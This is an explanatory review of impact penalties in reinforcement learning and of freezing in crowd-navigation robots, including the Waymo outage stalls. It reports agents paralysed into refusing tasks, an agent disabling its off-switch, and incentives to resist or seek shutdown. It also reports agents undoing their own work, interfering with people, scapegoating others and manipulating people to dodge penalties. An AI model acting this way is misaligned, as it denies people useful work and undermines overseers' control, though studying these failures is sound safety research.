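| Create patterns, no spawners | 0.48, 0.42, 0.26 | 499, 773, 980 | 0.35, 0.21, 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 0.76, 0.70, 0.49 | 69, 153, 566 | 0.27, 0.19, 0.12 |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 0.48, 0.29, 0.03 | 867, 996, 1,001 | 0.27, 0.23, 0.07 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0.76, 0.29, 0.01 | 131, 998, 1,001 | 0.28, 0.10, 0.01 |

Wainwright and Eckersley found that, without spawners, a penalty weight of λ = 1.0 gave a good trade-off, although the agents still did plenty of damage. At λ = 1.5, the agents creating patterns almost always ran out of time. With spawners, the same weight stopped nearly all useful work.

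The spawners changed the board whatever the agent did, and the agent was penalized for those changes. These penalties built up soon after the start of each level. Training ran the levels one after another, so an agent that left through the exit would start a new level and be penalized again. This gave the agents a reason to stay.

The removal task shows this at a lower penalty weight. With spawners and λ = 0.5, the agent completed 70% of the task, nearly as much as without a penalty, but it took an average of 988 steps instead of 131. The agent stayed active, though, and disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91 because destroying new growth brought the board closer to its starting state.

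In a separate navigation task, the agent only had to reach the exit. It succeeded in 64% of attempts without a penalty, 6.7% with λ = 0.1, and 3.4% with λ = 0.2. None of the weights tested reduced damage to green patterns, which rose from 0.62 without a penalty to 0.65 and then 0.75. Some of the failures came from incompetence rather than caution, since the agents had no memory and could walk in circles around an obstacle. But the unpenalized agent had the same handicap, so the penalty is the most likely reason for the drop in success.

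### AUP in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Random auxiliary goals would have been too hard to learn on such large boards, so they instead trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number, and used that number as the reward for one auxiliary goal. They also left out the division by SCALE, so their penalty weights aren't comparable with those in the gridworlds.

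AUP did best on the task of creating patterns among spawners, where the simple penalty had done badly. It earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty, with 39% of the side effects and in 67% of the time. On a board with many green patterns and no spawners, it earned less reward than the unpenalized agent, still caused 63% as many side effects, and took about 780 steps per level, compared with 472. AUP could therefore reduce damage without making the agent idle, but not on every board.

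The researchers then varied the final weight on the easiest task. The first row is the agent without a penalty.

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.1 halved side effects and barely reduced reward. Between 0.1 and 0.5, reward fell by 61% and side effects by 55%, so the agent caused more side effects per point of reward. At the highest weight, the agent stopped moving and received a perfect safety score.

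The number of auxiliary goals also mattered, even though the penalty was an average over them. With λ at 0.1, an agent with two goals earned 29.6, one with four earned 9.6, and one with eight earned 0.2. The agent with eight goals still did damage, with a side-effect score of 1.27. In the gridworlds, extra goals had made AUP safer without hurting its performance. The researchers were surprised by the reversal and couldn't explain it. The paralysis condition can't explain the damage either, because it applies to an agent that has found its best policy, and the agent with eight goals evidently hadn't found its own.

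### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still subtract an impact penalty from the task reward. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control one chosen feature of their surroundings and penalizes changes to the others, exempting the chosen feature much as Armstrong and Levinstein exempted the AI's message. The method divides λ by each feature's range so that the penalty for any single feature can't exceed λ, but the researchers still picked the weights themselves, using 10 for two of their algorithms and 2 for a third. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares actions with the no-op, as AUP does, but penalizes only harmful changes. *LCO* (2026) applies the same approach to language-model agents, subtracting an action's side effects from its contribution to the task at each step.

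Overman and Bayati tested their penalty on a language model playing text adventure games, in which some choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. They adjusted λ during play to keep violations near a chosen rate. In one game, the loosest setting cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% and left the reward about the same, at 55.5 against 54.0. In another, it cut violations from 30% to 12%, but reward fell from 435 to 343. The games had no no-op, so the fallback action was the choice with the fewest violations, and it kept the story moving. An agent that always took the fallback still earned 35 in the first game and 250 in the second, more than half of the reward earned without the penalty, whereas full caution in SafeLife earned nothing.

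Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied penalties for breaking specific rules and called the resulting paralysis the inaction trap. In one experiment, they trained a language model to prove theorems by penalizing every failed proof step, with no reward for success. Any penalty is too heavy when no plan earns a reward, and the model's success rate collapsed to about zero in all three runs, since the surest way to avoid failed steps is to attempt none. When they added credit for progress, the model still collapsed in two runs but reached a perfect score in the third.

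Keeping the reward for success and penalizing only plainly destructive acts, such as deleting files, worked better. On a set of command-line tasks, a small model's violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while its productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The penalty didn't apply to ordinary commands, so the model could avoid it without doing nothing. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, both too low to show whether the penalty makes a capable agent less successful.

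In simulated airline customer service, training with generic rules, such as confirming before a call, led the model to avoid risky calls again within a few rounds, because not making them kept it from breaking the rules. Rules taken from the airline's own policies didn't have this effect, because following them helped with the task, but on average they did no better than rewarding success alone.

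Training can also paralyze an agent at a penalty weight that should be low enough to avoid paralysis. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) simulates a model that can answer a question or abstain, with a 90% chance of being right on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0, then with λ = 4.5 answering an easy question scores 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one scores −3.4. The model should therefore answer the easy questions and skip the hard ones. By the paralysis condition, it should abstain from everything only if λ is above 0.9/0.1 = 9.

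The best policy in the simulation would have answered 46.9% of the questions, but the trained model answered none. Answers lost points on average, so training made the model answer all kinds of questions less often before it could learn to tell the easy ones from the hard ones. Li and Shi explain that such a model stays stuck because their training method learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same task, and there are none if the model abstains every time.

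## Why standing still is scored as harmless

In the examples above, the no-op always scored zero, which treats doing nothing as harmless. Crowd planners often have a similar exemption. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that roboticists most commonly define safety as the robot's body never overlapping with an obstacle. Some relax this definition so that a collision doesn't count against a robot that was standing still.

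### Safe as long as the robot isn't moving

The exemption arose because no robot can be guaranteed never to collide with anyone. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) explains why. Its robot is given only the top speed of the people around it. Someone who can walk at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 1.5 m of their present position after one second, and anywhere within 15 m after ten. This circle grows until it covers the whole floor. People might also step out from any spot the robot can't see, so each of those spots gets a growing circle too, and no path stays outside all the circles forever.

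Bouraine and colleagues therefore settle for passive motion safety, which guarantees that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. The robot must avoid any state in which it would hit something before it could stop, however it braked. They argue that a weak guarantee is better than none, and point out that there would be no collisions if every moving object obeyed the same rule.

For example, a robot travelling at 1 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs one second and 0.5 m to stop. A person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 m in that second, so the robot must start braking while they are at least 2 m apart. Once it has stopped, it meets the criterion even if the person then walks into it.

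Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *SafeGuardPF*, describe passive safety as a guarantee that the robot is never to blame for a collision. The planner in *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) relies on passive safety when pedestrians don't behave as expected, so the robot must always be able to stop fully before a potential collision.

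A robot can satisfy passive safety by stopping in a dangerous place, such as in front of someone who has no time to brake. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) raise this objection in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* and prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot must also leave others enough room to stop. If the person in the example takes half a second to react and then slows at 3 m/s², the required gap grows by 1.1 m, from 2 m to about 3.1 m. The larger gap makes the robot more likely to freeze in a crowd, where people are only about 1 m apart at a density of one person per square metre.

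Passive safety also doesn't require the robot to get anywhere, so a robot that never moves satisfies it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove separately that, under stated conditions, a robot that obeys their safety rules can still reach its waypoints and cross intersections.

### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

In work on impact penalties, the exemption comes from the choice of baseline. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three:

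- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Under both inaction baselines, an agent that never acts receives no penalty. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline partly for this reason. Under the starting-state baseline, which SafeLife's simple penalty used, an idle agent can still be penalized because the world can change on its own.

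Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in two small worlds with a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. In the other, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. The agent can get there equally fast whether or not it removes the sushi on the way. The table gives the results for AUP's deviation measure, counting both gains and losses.

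| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi away | Agent saves the vase |
| Inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase |

Taking the sushi away is an example of interference, in which the agent prevents a change it had no part in. Under the starting-state baseline, an eaten meal and a broken vase are both departures from how things began, so the same penalty that leads the agent to protect the vase also leads it to stop the person from eating.

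Putting the vase back is an example of offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase stays intact, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent scores 50 − 15 = 35 points if it rescues the vase and leaves it safe for 15 steps, but 50 − 2 = 48 if it puts the vase back after two. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses points only once, for the rescue itself, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

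Repeated penalties can also make the agent do nothing. If the rescue earned only 10 points, permanently saving the vase would score 10 − 15 = −5 under the inaction baseline, which is worse than doing nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, it would score 10 − 1 = 9. The longer a benefit lasts, the more the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for producing it.

The researchers tried eight penalty weights for each combination and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the failures in the table. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone and almost always handled the vase correctly. The penalties therefore caused harm that would otherwise have been rare. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their own worlds. With a starting-state baseline, AUP blocked the pallet it should have left alone, and with an inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt.

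The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects, which is why the trial-and-error version of AUP disabled its off-switch. The usual fix is to compare two forecasts of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, one with its latest action and one without it.

But this forecast can discourage an agent from preventing harm it has set in motion. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and the penalty stays even if it then closes the door and saves the vase. Closing the door would be good offsetting, but the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do it. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that can distinguish desirable offsetting from undesirable offsetting.

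### Courtesy as an impact measure

Robotics has produced a penalty with an explicit baseline of its own. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, were worried about aggression rather than freezing. Planners that forecast people's movements and stayed out of the way had been conservative, but newer planners that modelled people's reactions had begun to cut drivers off, because they could count on them to brake. The researchers therefore gave the car this cost to minimize:

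C_robot = C_self + λ_c · C_court

C_court = max{0, C_human − C_alt}

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_human is the cost to a human driver who responds as well as possible to the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative world. The weight λ_c sets how much courtesy counts. This has the same structure as an impact penalty, with C_alt as the baseline and the increase in the driver's cost as the deviation measure.

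Sun, Zhan and colleagues consider three alternative worlds:

- The robot is absent, and the driver has the road to themselves.
- The robot is fully helpful and does whatever suits the driver best.
- The robot continues as before, for instance by keeping its current speed.

The robot does not just stop in any of these worlds. A car that halts in front of a driver raises C_human and is penalized for it, whereas a no-op in AUP incurs no penalty. The robot-absent world resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody ever switched the agent on. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also uses a world without the agent as the dividing line between beneficial and detrimental performance, and it models that world separately from anything the agent can do. The difference between an absent robot and an inactive one matters for physical robots, because a robot that does nothing can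 still block a doorway.

The choice of alternative can decide who goes first. In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right while the robot car approaches from the left, going straight. The driver could turn at once if the robot were absent or fully helpful, but would have to slow down if the robot continued as before. Suppose the driver's cost is 2 for turning at once and 5 for waiting, the robot's cost for giving way is 1.5, and λ_c is 1.

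| Alternative world | C_alt | Robot's cost if it goes first | Robot's cost if it gives way | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | Driver |
| Robot fully helpful | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | Driver |
| Robot continues as before | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | Robot |

The costs are invented, but the last column matches the simulation.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues also considered penalizing the robot for all of the driver's costs, with no baseline. They decided against it because this would penalize the robot for costs it hadn't caused, which might make it too conservative. In the example, the robot's cost would be 5 for going first and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for giving way, so it would always give way.

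But subtracting a baseline isn't enough to prevent this, since subtracting the same number from both options doesn't change which has the lower cost. The baseline affects the robot's choice only because C_court can't fall below zero. If the baseline is the robot continuing as before, it equals 5, and the robot gets no credit for lowering the driver's cost to 2. The fully helpful baseline is already the lowest cost the driver could have, so the limit at zero never takes effect, and the robot makes the same choices as if it were penalized for the driver's full cost. A baseline therefore makes the robot less timid only if it includes some cost to the driver that the robot could have prevented.

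The fully helpful baseline can also cause interference. In another simulation, an obstacle in the robot's lane forces it to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver is approaching. A third car is following the robot. With a high enough λ_c, the robot backs up to block the third car until the oncoming driver has passed. The researchers admit that this may not be practical on real roads. As in the sushi problem, the robot obstructs somebody else to keep the world close to its baseline.

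All these simulations involved one human driver whose costs the robot knew. To test whether people drive courteously, the researchers fitted cost functions with and without a courtesy term to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway. On another 53 lane changes, the version with the term came closer to what the drivers had done. This suggests that people do take account of the trouble they cause, but it can't show which baseline they use, because all three baselines gave the same C_alt in the researchers' lane-change simulations.

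### When doing nothing crashes the car

A cleaning robot can usually stop without hurting anyone, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that stops controlling a car on a highway will probably crash. The inaction baseline is then a crash, and the agent's other actions look good or bad compared with it.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where a no-op at any point would lead to a crash. The agent could spill coffee in the car without being penalized, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

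AUP could produce a worse result, because it also penalizes gains. Suppose the auxiliary goals are worth 10 in total if the car stays on the road and 1 if it crashes, and the agent looks far enough ahead to foresee the crash. Steering then changes their value by 9 compared with doing nothing, and AUP divides that change by their value after doing nothing, which is 1. At the default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 9, or about 6 points, for steering and zero for doing nothing. Unless driving brings more than 6 points of reward, the agent does best to let the car crash.

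One remedy is to replace the no-op with a safer default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues say that experts could design one by hand, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Roboticists already accept that the right fallback depends on the machine. Bouraine and colleagues mention braking for a car and circling for a plane.

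### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

Even at low speed, stopping can do serious harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the company could handle them.

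KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the cars idled while waiting for remote help, and that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Company data in Wang (2026), *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

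The cars were waiting for an answer rather than rejecting every path ahead, so this wasn't strictly the freezing robot problem. But by Waymo's own account, they were too cautious. The company says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" and has since updated its cars to cross dark intersections more decisively. The checks made sense only if a waiting car did little harm, which had apparently been true in smaller outages.

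Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the engineering standard for automated driving should set minimum requirements for a "minimal risk condition", the state a car falls back to when it can't continue. Stopping in a busy lane wouldn't automatically qualify under such a rule.

Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and suggested that the company's system may treat each car as independent. One stalled car might delay a few drivers by a minute or two, but hundreds stalled at once can bring traffic to a standstill, so a system that assessed each stop separately would greatly underestimate the harm.

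Human drivers are already held responsible for stopping in the wrong place. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* (July 2026), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency responders. It noted that people who do the same face fines and even jail.

### Charging an agent for doing nothing

If paralysis arises partly because the no-op scores zero, an obvious remedy is to penalize it by an amount c, so that doing nothing scores −c. In the earlier example with no safe window, the careful plan scored 1 − 4λ and the careless plan scored 1.5 − 5λ. With c = 2, the careful plan still beats the careless one when λ is above 0.5, and it now also beats the no-op when λ is below 0.75, so there is a safe window between those two values.

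Penalizing inaction can lead an agent to cause damage when the careless plan is the only way to do the task. At λ = 0.6, that plan scores −1.5. An agent with no penalty for doing nothing would decline the task, but an agent that loses 2 points for doing nothing would carry out the plan and cause the damage. The penalty works like a bonus for acting, whether or not the action is harmful.

The 2 points don't correspond to any real harm either. An agent that stands idle in the crate world isn't in anybody's way. It loses only the reward for reaching the goal, which its calculation already includes. An accurate penalty for the harm done by waiting would therefore be zero, and the agent would still stand idle.

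A flat penalty for idling would also affect how the agent responds to being switched off. Suppose it loses 0.1 points for every idle step, and its operator switches it off with 20 steps left. If the penalty continues after shutdown, the agent loses 2 points by being switched off, which gives it a reason to disable the switch. If the penalty ends at shutdown, an agent with nothing useful to do can avoid losing 2 points by getting itself switched off. Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without seeking it, and leaving the no-op unpenalized helps keep the agent neutral.

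Changing the default could cause similar trouble. In the off-switch world, an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so staying on counts as a departure from the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that, under this baseline, the agent left the switch alone when it was penalized for both gains and losses, but disabled it when relative reachability or AUP's measure penalized only losses. If the default were instead to carry on as before, staying on would no longer be a departure, and this protection would disappear.

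Lindner and colleagues make a related objection to one proposed fix for offsetting, which is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains complete. The agent would stop putting the vase back, but it would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because that would end its rewards.

A narrower penalty would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only the burden that a machine's presence places on other people, compared with its absence. A robot parked against a wall would incur almost no penalty and could accept shutdown there. A robot in a doorway would have a reason to move aside before letting anyone switch it off, which is sensible in an ordinary building but dangerous if the operator needs it to stop at once.

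### Charging a robot for standing in the way

Unlike the agent in the crate world, a robot in a crowd can cause problems for people by waiting. A penalty for causing those problems would help it choose where to stop. The delivery robot at the police operation in Arizona, for example, would have had a reason to wait somewhere else.

Whether a penalty for standing still would get a frozen robot moving depends on how its planner uses the penalty. If the planner has a hard safety limit and the penalty only lowers the score for stopping, the robot stays frozen. In the corridor with three people abreast, every route forward still fails the safety test, so the robot stands still however large the penalty is.

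The planner could instead apply the same safety test to standing still. It forecasts that the three people will walk straight on, so one of them will walk into the robot even if it stops. Under passive safety, that collision doesn't count against the robot because the robot is at rest. If it did count, standing still would fail the test too, and the robot could only back out of the corridor ahead of the group. The robot would then be even more conservative, because the forecast still wouldn't include anyone making room.

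## Who answers for other people's reactions

A robot can get through the three-person corridor only if its forecast includes people making room. Trautman considers two ways to add this. One is to forecast how people would react to each path the robot might take, then pick the path that suits the robot best. Trautman rejects this because it assumes that the robot can control the crowd, which would make it "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. The other is a joint model, which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everyone's paths together, without giving anyone priority.

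### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman's joint model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate forecast for the robot and for each person. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole paths in which paths become less probable the further they are from the most likely one.

Taken separately, these forecasts would let people walk through one another. The model therefore multiplies them by an interaction term, ψ:

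p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f_1 | z_1) · … · p(f_n | z_n)

Here f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the people's paths, z stands for the observations so far, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The interaction term is itself a product, with one factor for each pair of bodies at each time step:

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two bodies at that moment, h sets how far the repulsion reaches, and α, which Trautman kept between 0.9 and 0.99, sets its strength. The factor is close to 1 when the bodies are far apart and drops to 1 − α when they are in the same place, so one near-collision makes the whole combination of paths improbable.

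The planner searches for the most probable combination of paths, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination. The planner repeats this with new observations about ten times a second. An exact search would take too long, so the planner draws random paths from the separate forecasts, groups them into sets with one path per body, and weights each set by ψ.

In the corridor, the three people walk 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2 m from the left wall, and the robot's centre must stay more than 0.6 m from each of theirs. If the two on the left each move 10 cm away from the other, to 0.7 and 2.1 m, its centre can pass anywhere between 1.3 and 1.5 m.

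Whether the joint model predicts this depends on the spread of the forecasts. Suppose the robot passes at 1.4 m, with h = 0.6 m and α = 0.99, and consider only its two neighbours at the moment of passing. If they stay where they are, ψ is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. If both shift, ψ rises to 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, but each person has left their most likely path. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m in each sideways position, the two shifts together multiply the probability by 0.78, which gives 0.19, so making room is more probable than staying put. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the multiplier is 0.37 and the result is 0.09, so staying put is more probable.

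In predict-then-plan, a wide forecast closed gaps, but here it opens them, because the model treats the spread as readiness to leave the preferred path. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, call this readiness flexibility and define it as willingness to compromise. But a forecast can also be wide because the planner has little information about where somebody is going. A person who walks unsteadily has a wide forecast and may be the least able to step aside. Trautman and Patel concede that their model of flexibility is "impoverished".

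The model has some protection against people who won't cooperate. As the robot approaches somebody who keeps walking straight, the observations outweigh the initial assumption that the person will yield, and the robot goes around them. Trautman reports seeing this in the dining hall.

### The cafeteria trial

Trautman first tested the joint model on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In ten tests, the planner took the place of someone who had walked through a crowd. Its paths were about 8% shorter on average than those of a predict-then-plan planner, which usually went around the crowd. But the people in the video had already made room for the person the planner replaced, so only a live trial could show whether people would make room for a robot.

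The dining hall trial lasted about three months. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between a buffet, a pizza station and a soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 m/s, while overhead cameras tracked the diners. People didn't notice an early version, so Trautman gave the robot a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

Trautman followed a few metres behind the robot with an emergency stop. If it came within 1 m of a person or a wall, and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision, he stopped it and counted the run as unsafe. The table covers the three planners whose safety he compared. The predict-then-plan planner and the second joint model both allowed for several possible destinations per person, such as the pizza station or the soda fountain.

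| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint model, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint model, several destinations per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The predict-then-plan planner made more of its runs in dense crowds, so the raw figures exaggerate its disadvantage. The last column corrects for this by using Trautman's results for each density to estimate how each joint model would have done in the crowds that the predict-then-plan planner faced. The better joint model was unsafe a third as often as predict-then-plan in the raw figures, but half as often by this estimate.

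The difference is still large, but the person who designed the planners also decided when to press the stop button. Trautman tried to behave the same way in every run, but says that somebody walking close behind the robot probably affected the crowd too.

Predict-then-plan was unsafe in more than half of its runs once density reached about 0.3 people per square metre, and in more than 80% once it reached 0.55. The better joint model was unsafe in less than 30% of its runs at densities up to 0.65. Above 0.8, where diners were almost shoulder to shoulder, all three planners usually failed. The better joint model had only five runs in the two densest groups, and all five were unsafe. A joint model therefore raises the density at which a robot becomes unsafe, but the trial gives no evidence that it removes the limit.

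Much of the danger came from needless manoeuvres rather than from stopping. The predict-then-plan robot often crept along the edge of the room to avoid the crowd, but it couldn't steer precisely enough to stay clear of the walls. The joint planners headed into the middle, where diners made way. Even the simpler joint model did better than predict-then-plan, despite its cruder forecasts of individuals. This supports Trautman's argument that better forecasts of individuals would not solve the problem.

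A fourth planner came closer to literal freezing. It drove in a straight line and adjusted only its speed, and in 80 runs it never made progress through a crowd denser than 0.55 people per square metre on average. When blocked, it stopped completely and waited until enough people had left, whereas the joint planner kept turning on the spot to search for a path. Trautman notes that people find a motionless robot hard to interpret, so diners may have been less aware that it needed room.

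Six people also drove the robot by remote control, for 85 runs in all. Trautman writes that the better joint model performed comparably with them, referring to travel time in completed runs. The human drivers were safer, since none of their runs needed an emergency stop. The thesis extends the comparison to densities near one person per square metre, but the later journal article, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), gives the density as nearly 0.8.

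A planner with a good model of people can still fail if it searches that model badly. Trautman and Patel tested a revised joint model in 181 short runs through the recorded Zurich crowd. The planner took a path more than 25% longer than the human's in 1% of runs when it used a search method that improves on promising paths. When they replaced this method with 100,000 random guesses, the figure rose to 62%. They suggest that random guesses rarely find a combination of paths in which everybody makes way. The recorded pedestrians couldn't respond to the robot, and Trautman and Patel accept that such tests can rule a planner out but can't show that it will work among real people.

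### When willingness to yield changes

The joint model keeps each person's flexibility fixed throughout an encounter. In the corridor example, it predicts that the two neighbours will stay put if the standard deviation is below 0.15 m and move aside if it is above. A planner with the wrong value will therefore be too timid or too bold.

Sun, Trautman and Murphey argue that no fixed value for flexibility can be right, because people adjust their flexibility as they meet. A pedestrian in an open room might take any of many paths, but close to a doorway the same pedestrian keeps to one side. In their example of a doorway with room for both the pedestrian and the robot, a joint planner still uses the pedestrian's open-room flexibility. It predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then dart through the gap, and it plans a similarly aggressive dash for the robot. Predict-then-plan goes to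 the opposite extreme and treats the pedestrian as having no flexibility. Sun, Trautman and Murphey call the general problem human robot pacing mismatch.

The proposed fix is distribution space coupling. The planner chooses a whole distribution of positions for each party at each time step, rather than a single path with a fixed spread around it. It keeps each distribution as close as possible to that party's original preferences while holding expected safety above a threshold. The spread can then narrow near the door, leaving space for the robot, and both parties pass at once.

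The only evidence is one computed example with one robot and one pedestrian, which the researchers call anecdotal. They also say that solving the problem requires modelling changes in flexibility, but a single example can't establish that. Trautman and Patel had already suggested that flexibility might change during an encounter, but they didn't know how to measure it. Without a measurement, nobody can check whether real pedestrians adjust as the planner predicts.

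A related method has had more testing. In *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) object that joint models assume cooperation, as if the robot and the people shared a single objective. Their planner, BRNE, gives each party its own aims of avoiding collisions and staying near its preferred path. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of path distributions in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. To find one, it repeatedly updates each party's distribution in response to the others', so it doesn't have to fix in advance how far each will give way.

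The researchers tested BRNE in 33 episodes with recorded crowds averaging 44 pedestrians. It hit one pedestrian and never froze. The route planner that gave BRNE its general direction hit 37 pedestrians when used alone. Each of the four other planners finished all but one episode, so these tests provide little evidence about which planners freeze more. In simulations with five pedestrians who reacted to the robot, BRNE came too close to somebody in 18 of 100 runs. ORCA, which also controlled the simulated pedestrians, never did. A four-legged robot running BRNE then completed ten live demonstrations among 4 to 10 people without colliding or freezing, but the researchers say these weren't meant as a benchmark.

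The recorded crowds are a strange test for a planner that relies on cooperation, because recorded people never step aside for the robot. A good score shows that the robot can recover when the cooperation it planned for doesn't happen. That matters for safety, but it doesn't show how much room people would make for the robot or how they would feel about it.

### Clinginess and scapegoating

It is hard to decide which of people's reactions should count against an impact-penalized agent. If the agent is penalized for every change in the world, whoever causes it, it has a reason to stop people from changing things. It might not only avoid a vase but also keep visitors away from it. This behavior is called clinginess, and the agent that took the sushi away from a hungry person was an example.

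Before developing AUP, Turner tried to cure clinginess in an earlier penalty, which applied to any change not on an approved list. The first idea was to use the inaction baseline:

penalized effects = effects(people's plan, agent's plan) − effects(people's plan, no-ops)

This works for a single decision but fails over a longer period, because the people in the comparison behave as if the agent had done nothing. Suppose an agent finds a cure for cancer. Nobody in the comparison world has heard of the cure, so each patient who takes it adds to the agent's impact, and the agent may do best to keep the cure secret.

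Predict-then-plan makes the same omission, since it predicts people's movements as if the robot weren't there. As a result, a robot in a corridor finds no path. When an impact penalty makes this omission, the agent is penalized for everything people do after they notice it.

Turner's next version let people in the comparison world react as though they had seen the agent carry out its plan, while the agent did nothing. This fails when a reaction depends on something the agent has moved. If the agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then chooses to break it, the person in the comparison world can't do so because the vase was never moved there, and the agent gets the blame for the person's choice.

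The final version resembles the stepwise baseline, with one forecast that includes the agent's next step and one that doesn't. The agent is held responsible for an effect only if the two forecasts differ on it and it actually occurs at the predicted time. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it is therefore not penalized for a broken vase. People's own decisions no longer count against the agent, which removes the clinginess.

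But exempting people's reactions lets the agent avoid the penalty by getting somebody else to do the damage, which is called scapegoating. Penalizing the agent for those reactions gives it a reason to control people. Turner suspected that this trade-off might be fundamental. A penalty that avoided both problems would have to distinguish a person who breaks a vase by choice from one who breaks it at gunpoint, and Turner saw no way to do so without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

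Krakovna agreed about the loophole but questioned the other half of the trade-off, because holding everybody still would be an enormous effect. An agent held responsible for people's reactions might therefore avoid influencing them unduly. She thought the real trade-off might be between manipulation and offsetting, as when the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. The inaction baseline discourages manipulation but can encourage offsetting, and the stepwise baseline does the reverse.

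She also pointed out that a stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. To catch them, the penalty would need accurate information about what causes what, and the agent could still have its impact through chains of consequences that are hard to model. Turner replied that each simulation would run indefinitely and so include the breakage, but agreed that modelling every such chain was a demanding requirement.

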